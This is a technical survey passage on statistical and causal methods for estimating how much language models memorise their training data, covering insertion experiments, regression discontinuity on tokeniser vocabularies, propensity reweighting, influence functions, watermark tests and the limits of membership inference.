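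In one experiment, an algorithm set the doses instead of fixing them at random. Every 1,000 steps, it tested the model on certain invented facts and adjusted how many texts about them to add. The dose therefore depended on the outcome, so comparing periods with many and few insertions would be misleading. The total effect is still clear, because the facts were so specific that a model trained without these texts would almost never answer questions about them correctly. By the end of the run, the model answered 25 per cent of these questions correctly.

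### Agreement with the DiD results

The insertion studies agree with the Pythia results on model size. Wei and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task when the number of copies was the same. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the effect of adding benchmark answers grew with model size across four models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

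The studies also agree that models forget, but not on how completely. In Pythia, all but the smallest model still showed a small average effect long after training on a text. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and found that when all the insertions came in the first quarter of the run, the final model had not memorised the texts. *Train Once, Answer All* inserted some benchmark questions only between about 30 and 60 billion tokens. Most of the effect faded over the remaining 150 billion tokens, but the questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect at the end. Differences in the texts and in how the studies measured memorisation may explain part of the disagreement.

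The results on recency also match. Wei and colleagues found that a model memorised more when all the insertions came in the last quarter of training than when they were spread throughout. Concentrating the copies in one quarter also puts them closer together, so comparing the first and last quarters, where the spacing is the same, is a better test of position. The model memorised much more from the last quarter. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the final model also showed clearer traces of watermarks from later in the run.

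This is stronger evidence about the effect of position in training than the Pythia profiles, because the researchers chose when the model saw the texts. The cause is still uncertain, since neither study tested different learning rate schedules. Like Lesci and colleagues, Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

Most of the effects in the insertion studies come from repeated texts, whereas the Pythia analysis covers a single pass over deduplicated data. There is less evidence on single exposures. *Train Once, Answer All* found that a standard loss-based attack could not identify ordinary texts the model had seen once. This result is compatible with a small average effect, which DiD can detect by averaging over many texts.

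### Comparing items around a cutoff

When a rule with a cutoff decides what goes into training, regression discontinuity compares items just inside the cutoff with those just outside, which are almost the same. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* uses this method to study the vocabulary of a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before a language model processes it.

Suppose the vocabulary contains "hello" as a single token, or subword. The model then has to predict one token whenever the word appears. Without that subword, the tokeniser might split the word into "he" and "llo", and the model would have to predict both. The treatment is including the subword in the vocabulary, and the outcome is the average log-probability that the model gives to its characters across the contexts where they appear. For a subword $v$, the effect is

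$$\psi_v = Y_1(v) - Y_0(v)$$

where $Y_1(v)$ is the outcome with $v$ in the vocabulary and $Y_0(v)$ is the outcome without it.

Comparing all the subwords in a tokeniser's vocabulary with all those left out would be unfair, because the vocabulary tends to contain more common character sequences. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a widely used method, builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring subwords and adding the result. The order of merges ranks the subwords, and merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance, such as 32,000. Subwords ranked 31,990 and 32,010 should be similar, but only the first is in the vocabulary.

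Let $\gamma_v$ be the rank of subword $v$ and $K$ the cutoff. The method estimates the jump in the average outcome at the cutoff:

$$\psi_{\text{RD}} = \lim_{k \to K^-} \mathbb{E}[Y(v) \mid \gamma_v = k] - \lim_{k \to K^+} \mathbb{E}[Y(v) \mid \gamma_v = k]$$

The first term approaches the cutoff from inside the vocabulary and the second from outside. The key assumption is continuity, meaning that without the treatment, the average outcome would change smoothly across the cutoff. This comparison does not assume parallel trends and needs only one checkpoint.

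Few subwords lie exactly at the cutoff, so the researchers used a window of 5,000 around it. They chose the line $f$ and the jump $\psi$ that minimise

$$\sum_v \big( Y(v) - f(\gamma_v) - \psi W_v \big)^2$$

where $W_v$ is 1 if the subword is in the vocabulary and 0 otherwise. The line accounts for any gradual change with rank. For example, if log-probability fell by 0.1 for every 1,000 ranks, the average ranks of two groups of 2,500 subwords on either side of the cutoff would be 2,500 apart. Their mean outcomes would differ by 0.25 even if inclusion had no effect. The line removes that difference.

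In a model with 57 million parameters and a BPE vocabulary of 32,000, the estimated log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for included subwords and −10.60 for excluded ones. The effect is the difference, 2.88, which means that including a subword in the vocabulary made the same characters about 18 times as probable. With WordPiece, another common tokeniser, the effect was 2.51. In a model with 850 million parameters it was around 1, which makes the characters about 2.7 times as probable.

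The effect also changed during training. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 it gives a one-token word a probability of about 1/32,000 and a two-token word a probability of about (1/32,000)². The initial effect is therefore about ln 32,000, or 10.4. In the experiments, the effect dropped sharply over the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew again, although a perfect model would show no effect.

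The estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 subwords but stabilised with at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff. More flexible curves gave similar results to a straight line. The method gives the effect only for subwords near the cutoff, but the outcome barely changed with rank on either side, which the researchers take as a sign that the result may hold further away.

This study measures the effect of a tokeniser's vocabulary, which is a different treatment from training on an example. The same design could work for training examples if developers select them by a score. Wei and colleagues, for instance, used web text from a pipeline that filters pages with a model. If developers keep every page above a fixed quality score, pages just below the cutoff could serve as the comparison group for pages just above it. Developers would have to keep and publish the scores and the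 rejected pages. Similarly, developers rarely publish the subwords that would have been added next to a tokeniser's vocabulary, so the tokeniser study had to train its own models.

Near-copies would complicate such a study, because two almost identical pages are likely to get almost the same quality score and fall on the same side of the cutoff. Accepted pages would then have more near-copies in the training data than rejected pages, and the jump at the cutoff would include the effect of training on those copies.

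### Reweighting the held-out texts

Even and colleagues propose a method for finished models when nobody assigned the texts to training at random and no convenient cutoff exists. It gives more weight to held-out texts that resemble the training data. The weights depend on the propensity score, $\pi(x)$, which is the probability that a text with features $x$ is one of the trained texts in the study. Researchers estimate it by training an ordinary classifier to distinguish trained from held-out texts, using the texts' content rather than the language model's scores.

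If $\hat{\pi}_j$ is the estimated propensity score of held-out text $j$, the weight of that text is $w_j = \hat{\pi}_j / (1 - \hat{\pi}_j)$. With $n_1$ trained texts, the estimator is

$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{trained}} - \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{j \in \text{held-out}} w_j Y_j$$

The first term is the mean score of the trained texts. The second estimates the score they would have had without training. Like DiD, the method estimates the average effect on texts that the model trained on.

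The table gives an invented example with 100 trained and 100 held-out texts, some formal and some informal. Each text's score is its log-likelihood per token, and training raises the scores of both formal and informal texts by 0.1.

| | Trained texts | Held-out texts | Trained score | Held-out score | Propensity score | Held-out weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 80 | 20 | −2.9 | −3.0 | 0.8 | 4 |
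| Informal | 20 | 80 | −3.4 | −3.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The simple averages are −3.0 for trained texts and −3.4 for held-out texts, so the difference is 0.4, four times the true effect. After weighting, the 20 formal held-out texts count as 80 and the 80 informal ones count as 20. The held-out average becomes −3.1, and the difference is 0.1, which matches the true effect.

The weights reduce precision, so these 100 held-out texts provide about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. That figure comes from a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

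#### The overlap condition

The method works only if every kind of text in the trained group could also appear in the held-out group. Even and colleagues express this overlap condition as

$$\pi(x) \le 1 - \eta$$

for every kind of trained text and some fixed $\eta$ greater than zero. If $\eta$ is 0.01, a single held-out text can have a weight of 99. If the trained group also included legal contracts and the held-out group had none, no weight could make up for the missing comparison.

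The classifier also has to capture every difference that affects both the scores and which group a text is in. For example, a classifier that only counts words cannot distinguish two texts that use the same words in a different order. The error bound that Even and colleagues prove is like the one for random assignment in the previous section, but it also includes the error in the estimated propensity scores. The sampling error grows as $\eta$ gets smaller.

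Two alternatives cope better with extreme weights. The first fits a regression on the held-out texts to predict scores from their features, then uses it to predict what the trained texts would have scored without training. The second combines this regression with the weights and gives a consistent estimate if either the regression or the weights are correct. Both still require overlap between the features of the trained and held-out texts.

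#### Tests on Pythia models

Even and colleagues tested the correction on a case where they could check the answer. They collected the titles of White House press statements from the Biden and second Trump administrations. They split the Biden titles into two groups and fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on one of them. They used the other Biden group as a closely matched control and the Trump titles as a deliberately poor comparison.

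With the Trump titles, the model's loss appeared to identify the training texts, with an AUC above 0.95. Propensity weighting lowered the AUC to about 0.6, close to the result with the Biden control group. Most of the apparent memorisation came from differences between the two administrations' titles.

The close match is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset where overlap is questionable. A title announcing an action by President Biden is very unlikely to appear under the next administration, so the weighted result may depend on a small number of generic titles. In an image test with controlled overlap, the correction lowered the AUC from about 0.72 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 for a like-for-like control.

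They then applied the method to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and six collections of text. They estimated the propensity scores from word counts using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Collections | Difference between trained and held-out texts | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, GitHub code, PubMed Central articles | Large | Most of the apparent memorisation disappeared |
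| Hacker News, Wikipedia, general web pages | Smaller | The estimates changed only modestly |

Even and colleagues conclude that the model memorised little of the first three collections. This agrees with earlier research, but they had no like-for-like control to confirm it. The correction mattered most in the collections where the groups are easiest to tell apart, but overlap is also weakest there, so those corrected estimates are the least reliable.

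They attribute the differences in these collections to deduplication, which also made the trained and held-out texts differ in the DiD study of Pythia. In that study, the mismatch causes bias only if the model improves at different rates on the different kinds of text.

#### Bounds that allow for differences between texts

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to privacy audits of finished models. It illustrates the problem with a program that always gives the same output and so reveals nothing about its data. If the known training texts are books from before 2020 and the comparison texts are from after 2023, an auditor can identify the training texts from their vocabulary and topics alone. An uncorrected audit would wrongly conclude that the program leaks private information.

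Their correction discards some correct guesses at random. In one version, the auditor keeps a correct guess about text $x$ with probability

$$\frac{\min(\pi(x),\, 1 - \pi(x))}{\max(\pi(x),\, 1 - \pi(x))}$$

If the propensity score is 0.5, the content gives no clue and the auditor always keeps the guess. The probability of keeping it falls to 1/4 at a score of 0.8 and to 1/99 at 0.99. If the content reveals the answer for every text, the auditor keeps almost no guesses. Cebere and colleagues prove that an audit is impossible without some overlap.

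In tests on artificial data with a known privacy level, the uncorrected audit eventually reported a lower bound above the true level as the two groups were made easier to tell apart, while the corrected bound remained valid. In tests on GPT-2-small, a language model, the corrected audit still gave informative bounds with computer-generated texts as the comparison group.

If errors in the propensity scores lead the auditor to overstate how easy the groups are to tell apart, the audit's bound is too low but still valid. With the weighting estimator of Even and colleagues, an error in either direction can bias the average effect.

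Researchers can show that a propensity model is wrong but cannot prove that it is right. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend publishing it with the audit data, so that others can try to build a better classifier. The same step would help a DiD study, because if a classifier can tell trained texts from held-out texts by their content, the split was probably not random.

#### Combining weights with DiD

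The weights can also apply to changes in scores, which the method of Callaway and Sant'Anna allows. Parallel trends then has to hold only between trained and held-out texts with the same features. In the earlier example of a mismatched held-out set, boilerplate made up 1 per cent of the training texts and 5 per cent of the held-out texts. Weighting each held-out boilerplate text by 0.2 and every other held-out text by about 1.04 would make the proportions equal and remove the bias, even though boilerplate improved faster than other text.

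Weighted DiD still needs overlap, but it can tolerate a fixed difference in scores that the classifier misses. It is therefore usually safer than weighting the final scores alone if saved checkpoints are available.

### Choosing a design

Random insertion relies on the most secure assumptions, but it requires being able to change the training data. For an existing model, the choice of method depends mainly on what its developers saved and published.

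| Design | Data needed | Key assumption | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiD | The training order, and scores of trained and held-out texts at checkpoints before and after training on a cohort | Without training on them, the trained texts would have changed as much on average as the held-out texts | Average effect on the examples in a cohort, at each later checkpoint |
| Random insertion | Control over the training data before the run, and a record of which texts went in | Chance decides which texts go in, and interference between them is limited | Average effect of a given number of copies on the chosen texts, or a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ in a privacy audit |
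| Regression discontinuity | The ranking and cutoff that decided what to include, and scores for items on both sides | Without the treatment, the average outcome would change smoothly at the cutoff | Average effect on items near the cutoff |
| Reweighting | Known trained and held-out texts, their scores from one model, and a classifier that separates the groups by content | The groups overlap, and the classifier captures every relevant difference between them | Average effect on the trained texts |

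## What can be said about one training example

DiD and most of the designs in the previous section estimate averages over groups of texts, but people affected by training often care about a single text, such as an article, a medical record or a password.

### What an average leaves open

Suppose the average effect on a cohort is 25 points of log-likelihood, as in the earlier worked example. Training may have raised every text's score by 25, or it may have raised one text in ten by 250 and left the rest unchanged. The DiD estimate is 25 in both cases, but the privacy risk is very different.

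The spread of the scores can hint at whether training affected all the texts equally or a few of them strongly. Suppose that, without training on them, the texts' changes between the two checkpoints would have a standard deviation of 60. If training adds 25 to every text, the standard deviation stays at 60. If it adds 250 to one text in ten and nothing to the rest, the effects have a standard deviation of 75. If these effects are unrelated to the untreated changes, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60^2 + 75^2}$, or about 96. A researcher could compare the spread of the trained texts' scores with that of the held-out texts. This comparison requires the whole distribution of untreated changes to match, which is a stronger assumption than parallel trends, and it can't identify which texts had the large effects.

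Applying the DiD formula to a single text gives

$$\hat{\tau}_{x,c} = \big(Y_c(x) - Y_{g-1}(x)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

If there is no anticipation, this equals

$$\tau_{x,c} + (u_x - \bar{u}_\infty)$$

where $u_x$ is how much the text's score would have changed without training on it, and $\bar{u}_\infty$ is the mean change among the held-out texts. Under parallel trends, the differences $u_x - \bar{u}_\infty$ average out to about zero over a large cohort. With a single text there is nothing to average, so the whole difference stays in the estimate.

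If a text rises by 60 points while the held-out texts rise by an average of 35, the estimated effect is 25 points. With a standard deviation of 60 points, the 95 per cent interval runs from −93 to 143. If the changes are normally distributed, about a third of texts would beat the held-out average by 25 points or more without any training on them. A standard deviation of 60 is also optimistic, since the assumptions in the earlier discussion of precision imply about 95.

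A gain of 250 is easier to detect because it is more than four standard deviations above the held-out average. But a Pythia cohort contains about a million sequences, and around 16 of them would be that far above the average by chance.

Scoring more texts does not reduce this noise, because it comes from differences in how fast the model learns to predict particular texts. A researcher could try to use the held-out texts to learn how to predict each text's untreated change from its content and earlier scores. The predictions would have to explain about 96 per cent of the variance in these changes for an effect of 25 to be twice the remaining standard deviation.

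Researchers can measure the effect of one text directly by rerunning part of the training. They restart from the last checkpoint before the model saw the text, repeat the original batches without it, and compare the two models' scores. Apart from small numerical differences between machines, the gap in scores is the effect of that text in that run. The rerun requires the optimiser's saved state as well as the model's parameters. Measuring an instantaneous effect takes only a short rerun, but measuring the residual effect of an early text would take almost a full run. Each additional text needs its own rerun.

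### Averages for smaller groups

Subgroup averages are a compromise. With a standard deviation of 60 points and a large held-out set, the standard error is about 6 points for 100 texts and 12 for 25 texts. In a subgroup of 23 texts, an effect of 25 points is about twice its standard error. Parallel trends must hold within each subgroup, so a researcher studying tables of numbers, for example, also needs held-out tables.

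The researcher also has to define the subgroups by something other than the change in score. Among 100 texts with no effect, the largest gain over the held-out average would typically be about 150 points, so picking the texts that gained most would show a large effect where there is none.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* suggests that unconventional texts, such as passages in capital letters, tables and multilingual documents, have the largest effects. Training on one news report in capitals raised the model's accuracy in predicting the report's tokens by 65 percentage points. The gain was less than 4 points for two near-identical notices about stock options. The effects peaked at intermediate difficulty, because the models could predict the easiest texts without training on them and could not learn the hardest ones even with training. These models went through their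 data 60 times, so the effects may differ in size after a single pass.

A subgroup average can narrow the range of plausible effects for a text, but it doesn't give the effect of that particular text. If the average effect is 80 points for tables and 10 for ordinary prose, a particular table probably has a larger effect than a particular news story, though effects may also differ greatly among tables.

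### Retraining on random subsets

The estimates in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* do concern individual documents. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some 2.1 million documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and 300 had not. The effect is the difference between their average scores:

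$$\widehat{\text{mem}}(x) = \text{mean score with } x - \text{mean score without } x$$

The method uses the same 400 models for every document, so the compute required does not grow with the number of documents. Feldman and Zhang studied image classifiers in a similar way in 2020.

The result is an average over random subsets, starting parameters and data orders, which Lesci and colleagues call architectural memorisation. Suppose a password is extractable in half of the runs that train on it and in none of the runs that don't. The average effect is 0.5, but the effect in any one model is either 0 or 1. The average is useful to a developer planning a new run, but less useful to someone whose password is in an existing model.

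Training on a quarter of the data also changes the effect. If a text has one near-copy in the full dataset, only about a quarter of the models train on that near-copy, so the text may seem more memorised than it would in a full run.

Researchers can instead remove one example at a time, but the number of training runs grows quickly. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on only 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one. This took 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting parameters and batches, apart from the missing example.

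A text's effect varies from run to run, which is a reason to average over seeds. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the starting parameters and batch composition change even the true effect of an example, and recommended treating that effect as a distribution. Scoring more texts with the same models does not solve the problem. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that one run's noise affects the scores of all texts together, and that researchers commonly average five or more runs on each subset.

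An average over runs can also miss an important effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) compares the whole distribution of a model's outputs with and without an example. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another made the predictions vary far more between runs but shifted the average only modestly, so an analysis of averages would have ranked that point as unimportant.

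### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They start from the finished parameters $\theta_T$ and the gradient of the loss on text $x$. Without $x$, the parameters would settle somewhere slightly worse for predicting it. How far they would move depends on the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss:

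$$\theta_{-x} \approx \theta_T + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta_T; x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\theta_{-x}$ stands for the parameters after removal. If the outcome is log-likelihood, the estimated effect of training on $x$ is approximately

$$\hat{\tau}_{x,T} \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla L(\theta_T; x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta_T; x)$$

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), that $H$ is positive definite, and that training has reached the minimum. Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically meet none of these conditions. The method also cannot produce a memorisation profile, because a mid-training checkpoint is not at a minimum. König and colleagues note, however, that influence functions accurately predict the effect of removing a training example for simple models such as linear and logistic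 regression.

For large networks, researchers modify the Hessian to make it invertible, which changes the quantity they estimate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without the sentence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues replace convexity with other assumptions and prove that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run. Because they treat training as random, their result supports using influence scores to predict how the distribution over runs would shift.

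Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high scores identify the right examples. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one GPT-2-type model on all the data and another without the examples containing that property. Comparing the two models let them check that the first had learned the property from those examples. They then ranked the training data with three versions of influence functions. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the property.

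Earlier attempts to trace facts to training documents also had mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55 per cent of the time. In another study, a keyword search found such documents better than influence scores did. A high influence score is therefore a reason to examine a document, but weak evidence that the model learned a particular fact from it.

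### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) handles the randomness of training by fixing the starting parameters and data order. It then estimates how one specific model would have turned out if an individual example had been changed, which is the same kind of counterfactual as $\tau_{x,c}$.

They give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, where 1 means ordinary training and 0 means leaving the example out. Let $f(w)$ be the final model's score on a chosen text. For small changes to the weights,

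$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} (w_i - 1)$$

Setting the weight of $x$ to 0 lowers the predicted score by $\partial f / \partial w_x$, so this derivative estimates the effect of training on $x$. The REPLAY algorithm computes the derivative exactly by working backwards through every training step, without assuming that training reached a minimum. The estimated effect is still approximate because the formula is linear.

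To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for instruction tuning of the language model Gemma-2B. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the image task and no better than chance on Gemma. The predictions got worse as the removed subsets grew. Each test removed many examples together (500 images for the classifier), so errors for single examples may have partly cancelled out.

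Compute is another obstacle. Each calculation gives the influence of every training example on one text's score and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Measuring memorisation requires a separate calculation for each text's own score, so 100 texts would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is about recovering the derivatives for many texts at once.

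Ilyas and Engstrom's language-model tests used fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and got much worse results over a full run. In a model with 86 million parameters, the running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over 30,518 steps that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7 per cent of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the derivative kept the scores finite, but their rank correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, close to chance.

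Shorter intervals worked far better. Lee and colleagues examined four windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, and the median rank correlation was at least 0.86 in each. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when they extended the window to 400 steps, although they also changed the batch size. The method may therefore suit instantaneous effects, but nobody has validated it for residual effects over a full pretraining run.

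Lee and colleagues also compared the scores of the same blocks of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. These scores measure each block's influence on arithmetic problems, and a block's effect on its own text may be more stable. The low correlations are still a reason not to use an average over retrained models to describe one text's effect in one model.

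### A planted item with a known baseline

Researchers who control training can plant a signal and calculate how it would behave without training, so they don't have to estimate the counterfactual. *Train Once, Answer All* did this with Gaussian watermarks, which are random noise added to a text's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model). The researchers drew each watermark $w$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and kept a record of it.

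To test for the watermark later, they computed the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original embeddings, $\nabla_e \ell$, and measured how closely it lined up with the noise:

$$z = \frac{\nabla_e \ell^\top w}{\sigma \|\nabla_e \ell\|}$$

If the model never trained on the watermark, the gradient and the noise are independent. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so $z$ has a standard normal distribution regardless of the text. We can therefore compute a valid p-value for a single item without needing a held-out group or assuming parallel trends. For example, $z$ exceeds 2.33 only 1 per cent of the time for such a model.

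Detecting a watermark is harder than avoiding a false alarm. If training raises the mean of $z$ to $\mu$, a test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent detects the watermark with probability

$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - \mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. That is about 3 per cent for $\mu = 0.5$ and 75 per cent for $\mu = 3$. *Train Once, Answer All* found detection rates above the 1 per cent baseline throughout training. Among items the model had seen only once, Gaussian watermarks were easier to detect than texts marked with a rare token.

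However, an outside publisher cannot add noise to a model's embeddings. The test also measures the trace left by the noise, not how much training improved the model's prediction of the text.

### Behaviours that belong to no single example

DiD needs a separate outcome for each example. The outcome can be the text's log-likelihood or the answer to a linked question. For example, given 1,000 invented biographies, each with a question about its subject, a researcher can train on some of them and compare the change in accuracy on their questions with the change on the held-out biographies' questions.

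A general trait such as flattery, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has no such link. Suppose the only outcome is the model's overall flattery rate $F_c$ at checkpoint $c$. Trained and held-out examples all have the same outcome, so the estimate is

$$(F_c - F_{g-1}) - (F_c - F_{g-1}) = 0$$

regardless of what the training data did.

A researcher could define a separate outcome for each conversation, such as how often the model flatters users about that conversation's topic. Suppose training on flattering conversations raises the rate from 20 to 50 per cent on their own topics and from 20 to 45 per cent on held-out topics, and that without training it would have stayed at 20. DiD gives an effect of 5 percentage points, which is the part specific to each topic. Training also caused the other 25 points, but DiD subtracts them as part of the general trend because they spread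 to all topics.

Influence functions and MAGIC can use any numerical outcome that changes smoothly with the parameters, so they can assign each example a share of a general trait. Those shares may be misleading. In a test by Lee and colleagues, worked arithmetic examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. But when the researchers removed all the worked examples from a stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed random data. The worked examples had a large effect as a group, partly because they shared the test's format.

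Models can also learn a behaviour from examples that do not display it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and models still learned the construction from related ones. To find out what caused a general trait, it is safer to remove or replace a whole category of data and compare the resulting models.

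### Proving that one document was used

DiD cannot establish whether a document was in the training data, because the method requires knowing when the model trained on it. With an open model such as Pythia, anyone can search the training data for the document. An author suing the developer of a closed model usually has neither the data nor the checkpoints that DiD needs.

Membership inference attacks try to fill this gap by checking whether a model's behaviour on a document, such as an unusually low loss, suggests that the model trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this is not sound evidence. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate:

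$$\text{FPR} = \Pr(\text{the test accuses the developer} \mid \text{the model did not train on } x)$$

Estimating this probability for document $x$ would require training many models without $x$. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and could rarely afford the runs.

Testing the one available model on other documents doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag a particular document. Zhang and colleagues imagine a document on which half of all models have a low loss even without training on it, while every other unseen document always has a high loss. A test that treats low loss as proof of training would have a false positive rate of one half for this document and zero for the others. DiD can average such differences away over a cohort, but not when the claim is about a single document.

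The comparison documents may also differ from $x$ in date or style. Even a perfect set of alternatives can fail, because publishing a document changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles.

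*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these attacks also often mistake texts or images similar to a training example for training data. It concludes that the attacks can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them it trained on.

Zhang and colleagues do endorse some kinds of evidence. Before publishing an article, a news site could hide a random nine-digit identifier in the page's code. Later it would rank all $10^9$ possible identifiers by the model's loss. If the model did not train on the page, the real identifier is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it falls among the best $k$ is at most

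$$\frac{k}{10^9}$$

For the best 1,000, that is one in a million. The test works only if the site chose the identifier at random and nobody copied it elsewhere. It can then establish that the model trained on the identifier, but not how much the model learned from the article.

An author can also mark a text by using a random key to favour certain words, then test whether the model's output favours them too. Both methods require the author to act before publication. For works already published, Zhang and colleagues recommend trying to extract a long, distinctive passage from the model, because it is very unlikely to reproduce one by chance. The passage has to be original, since models can often complete boilerplate without having trained on an exact copy.
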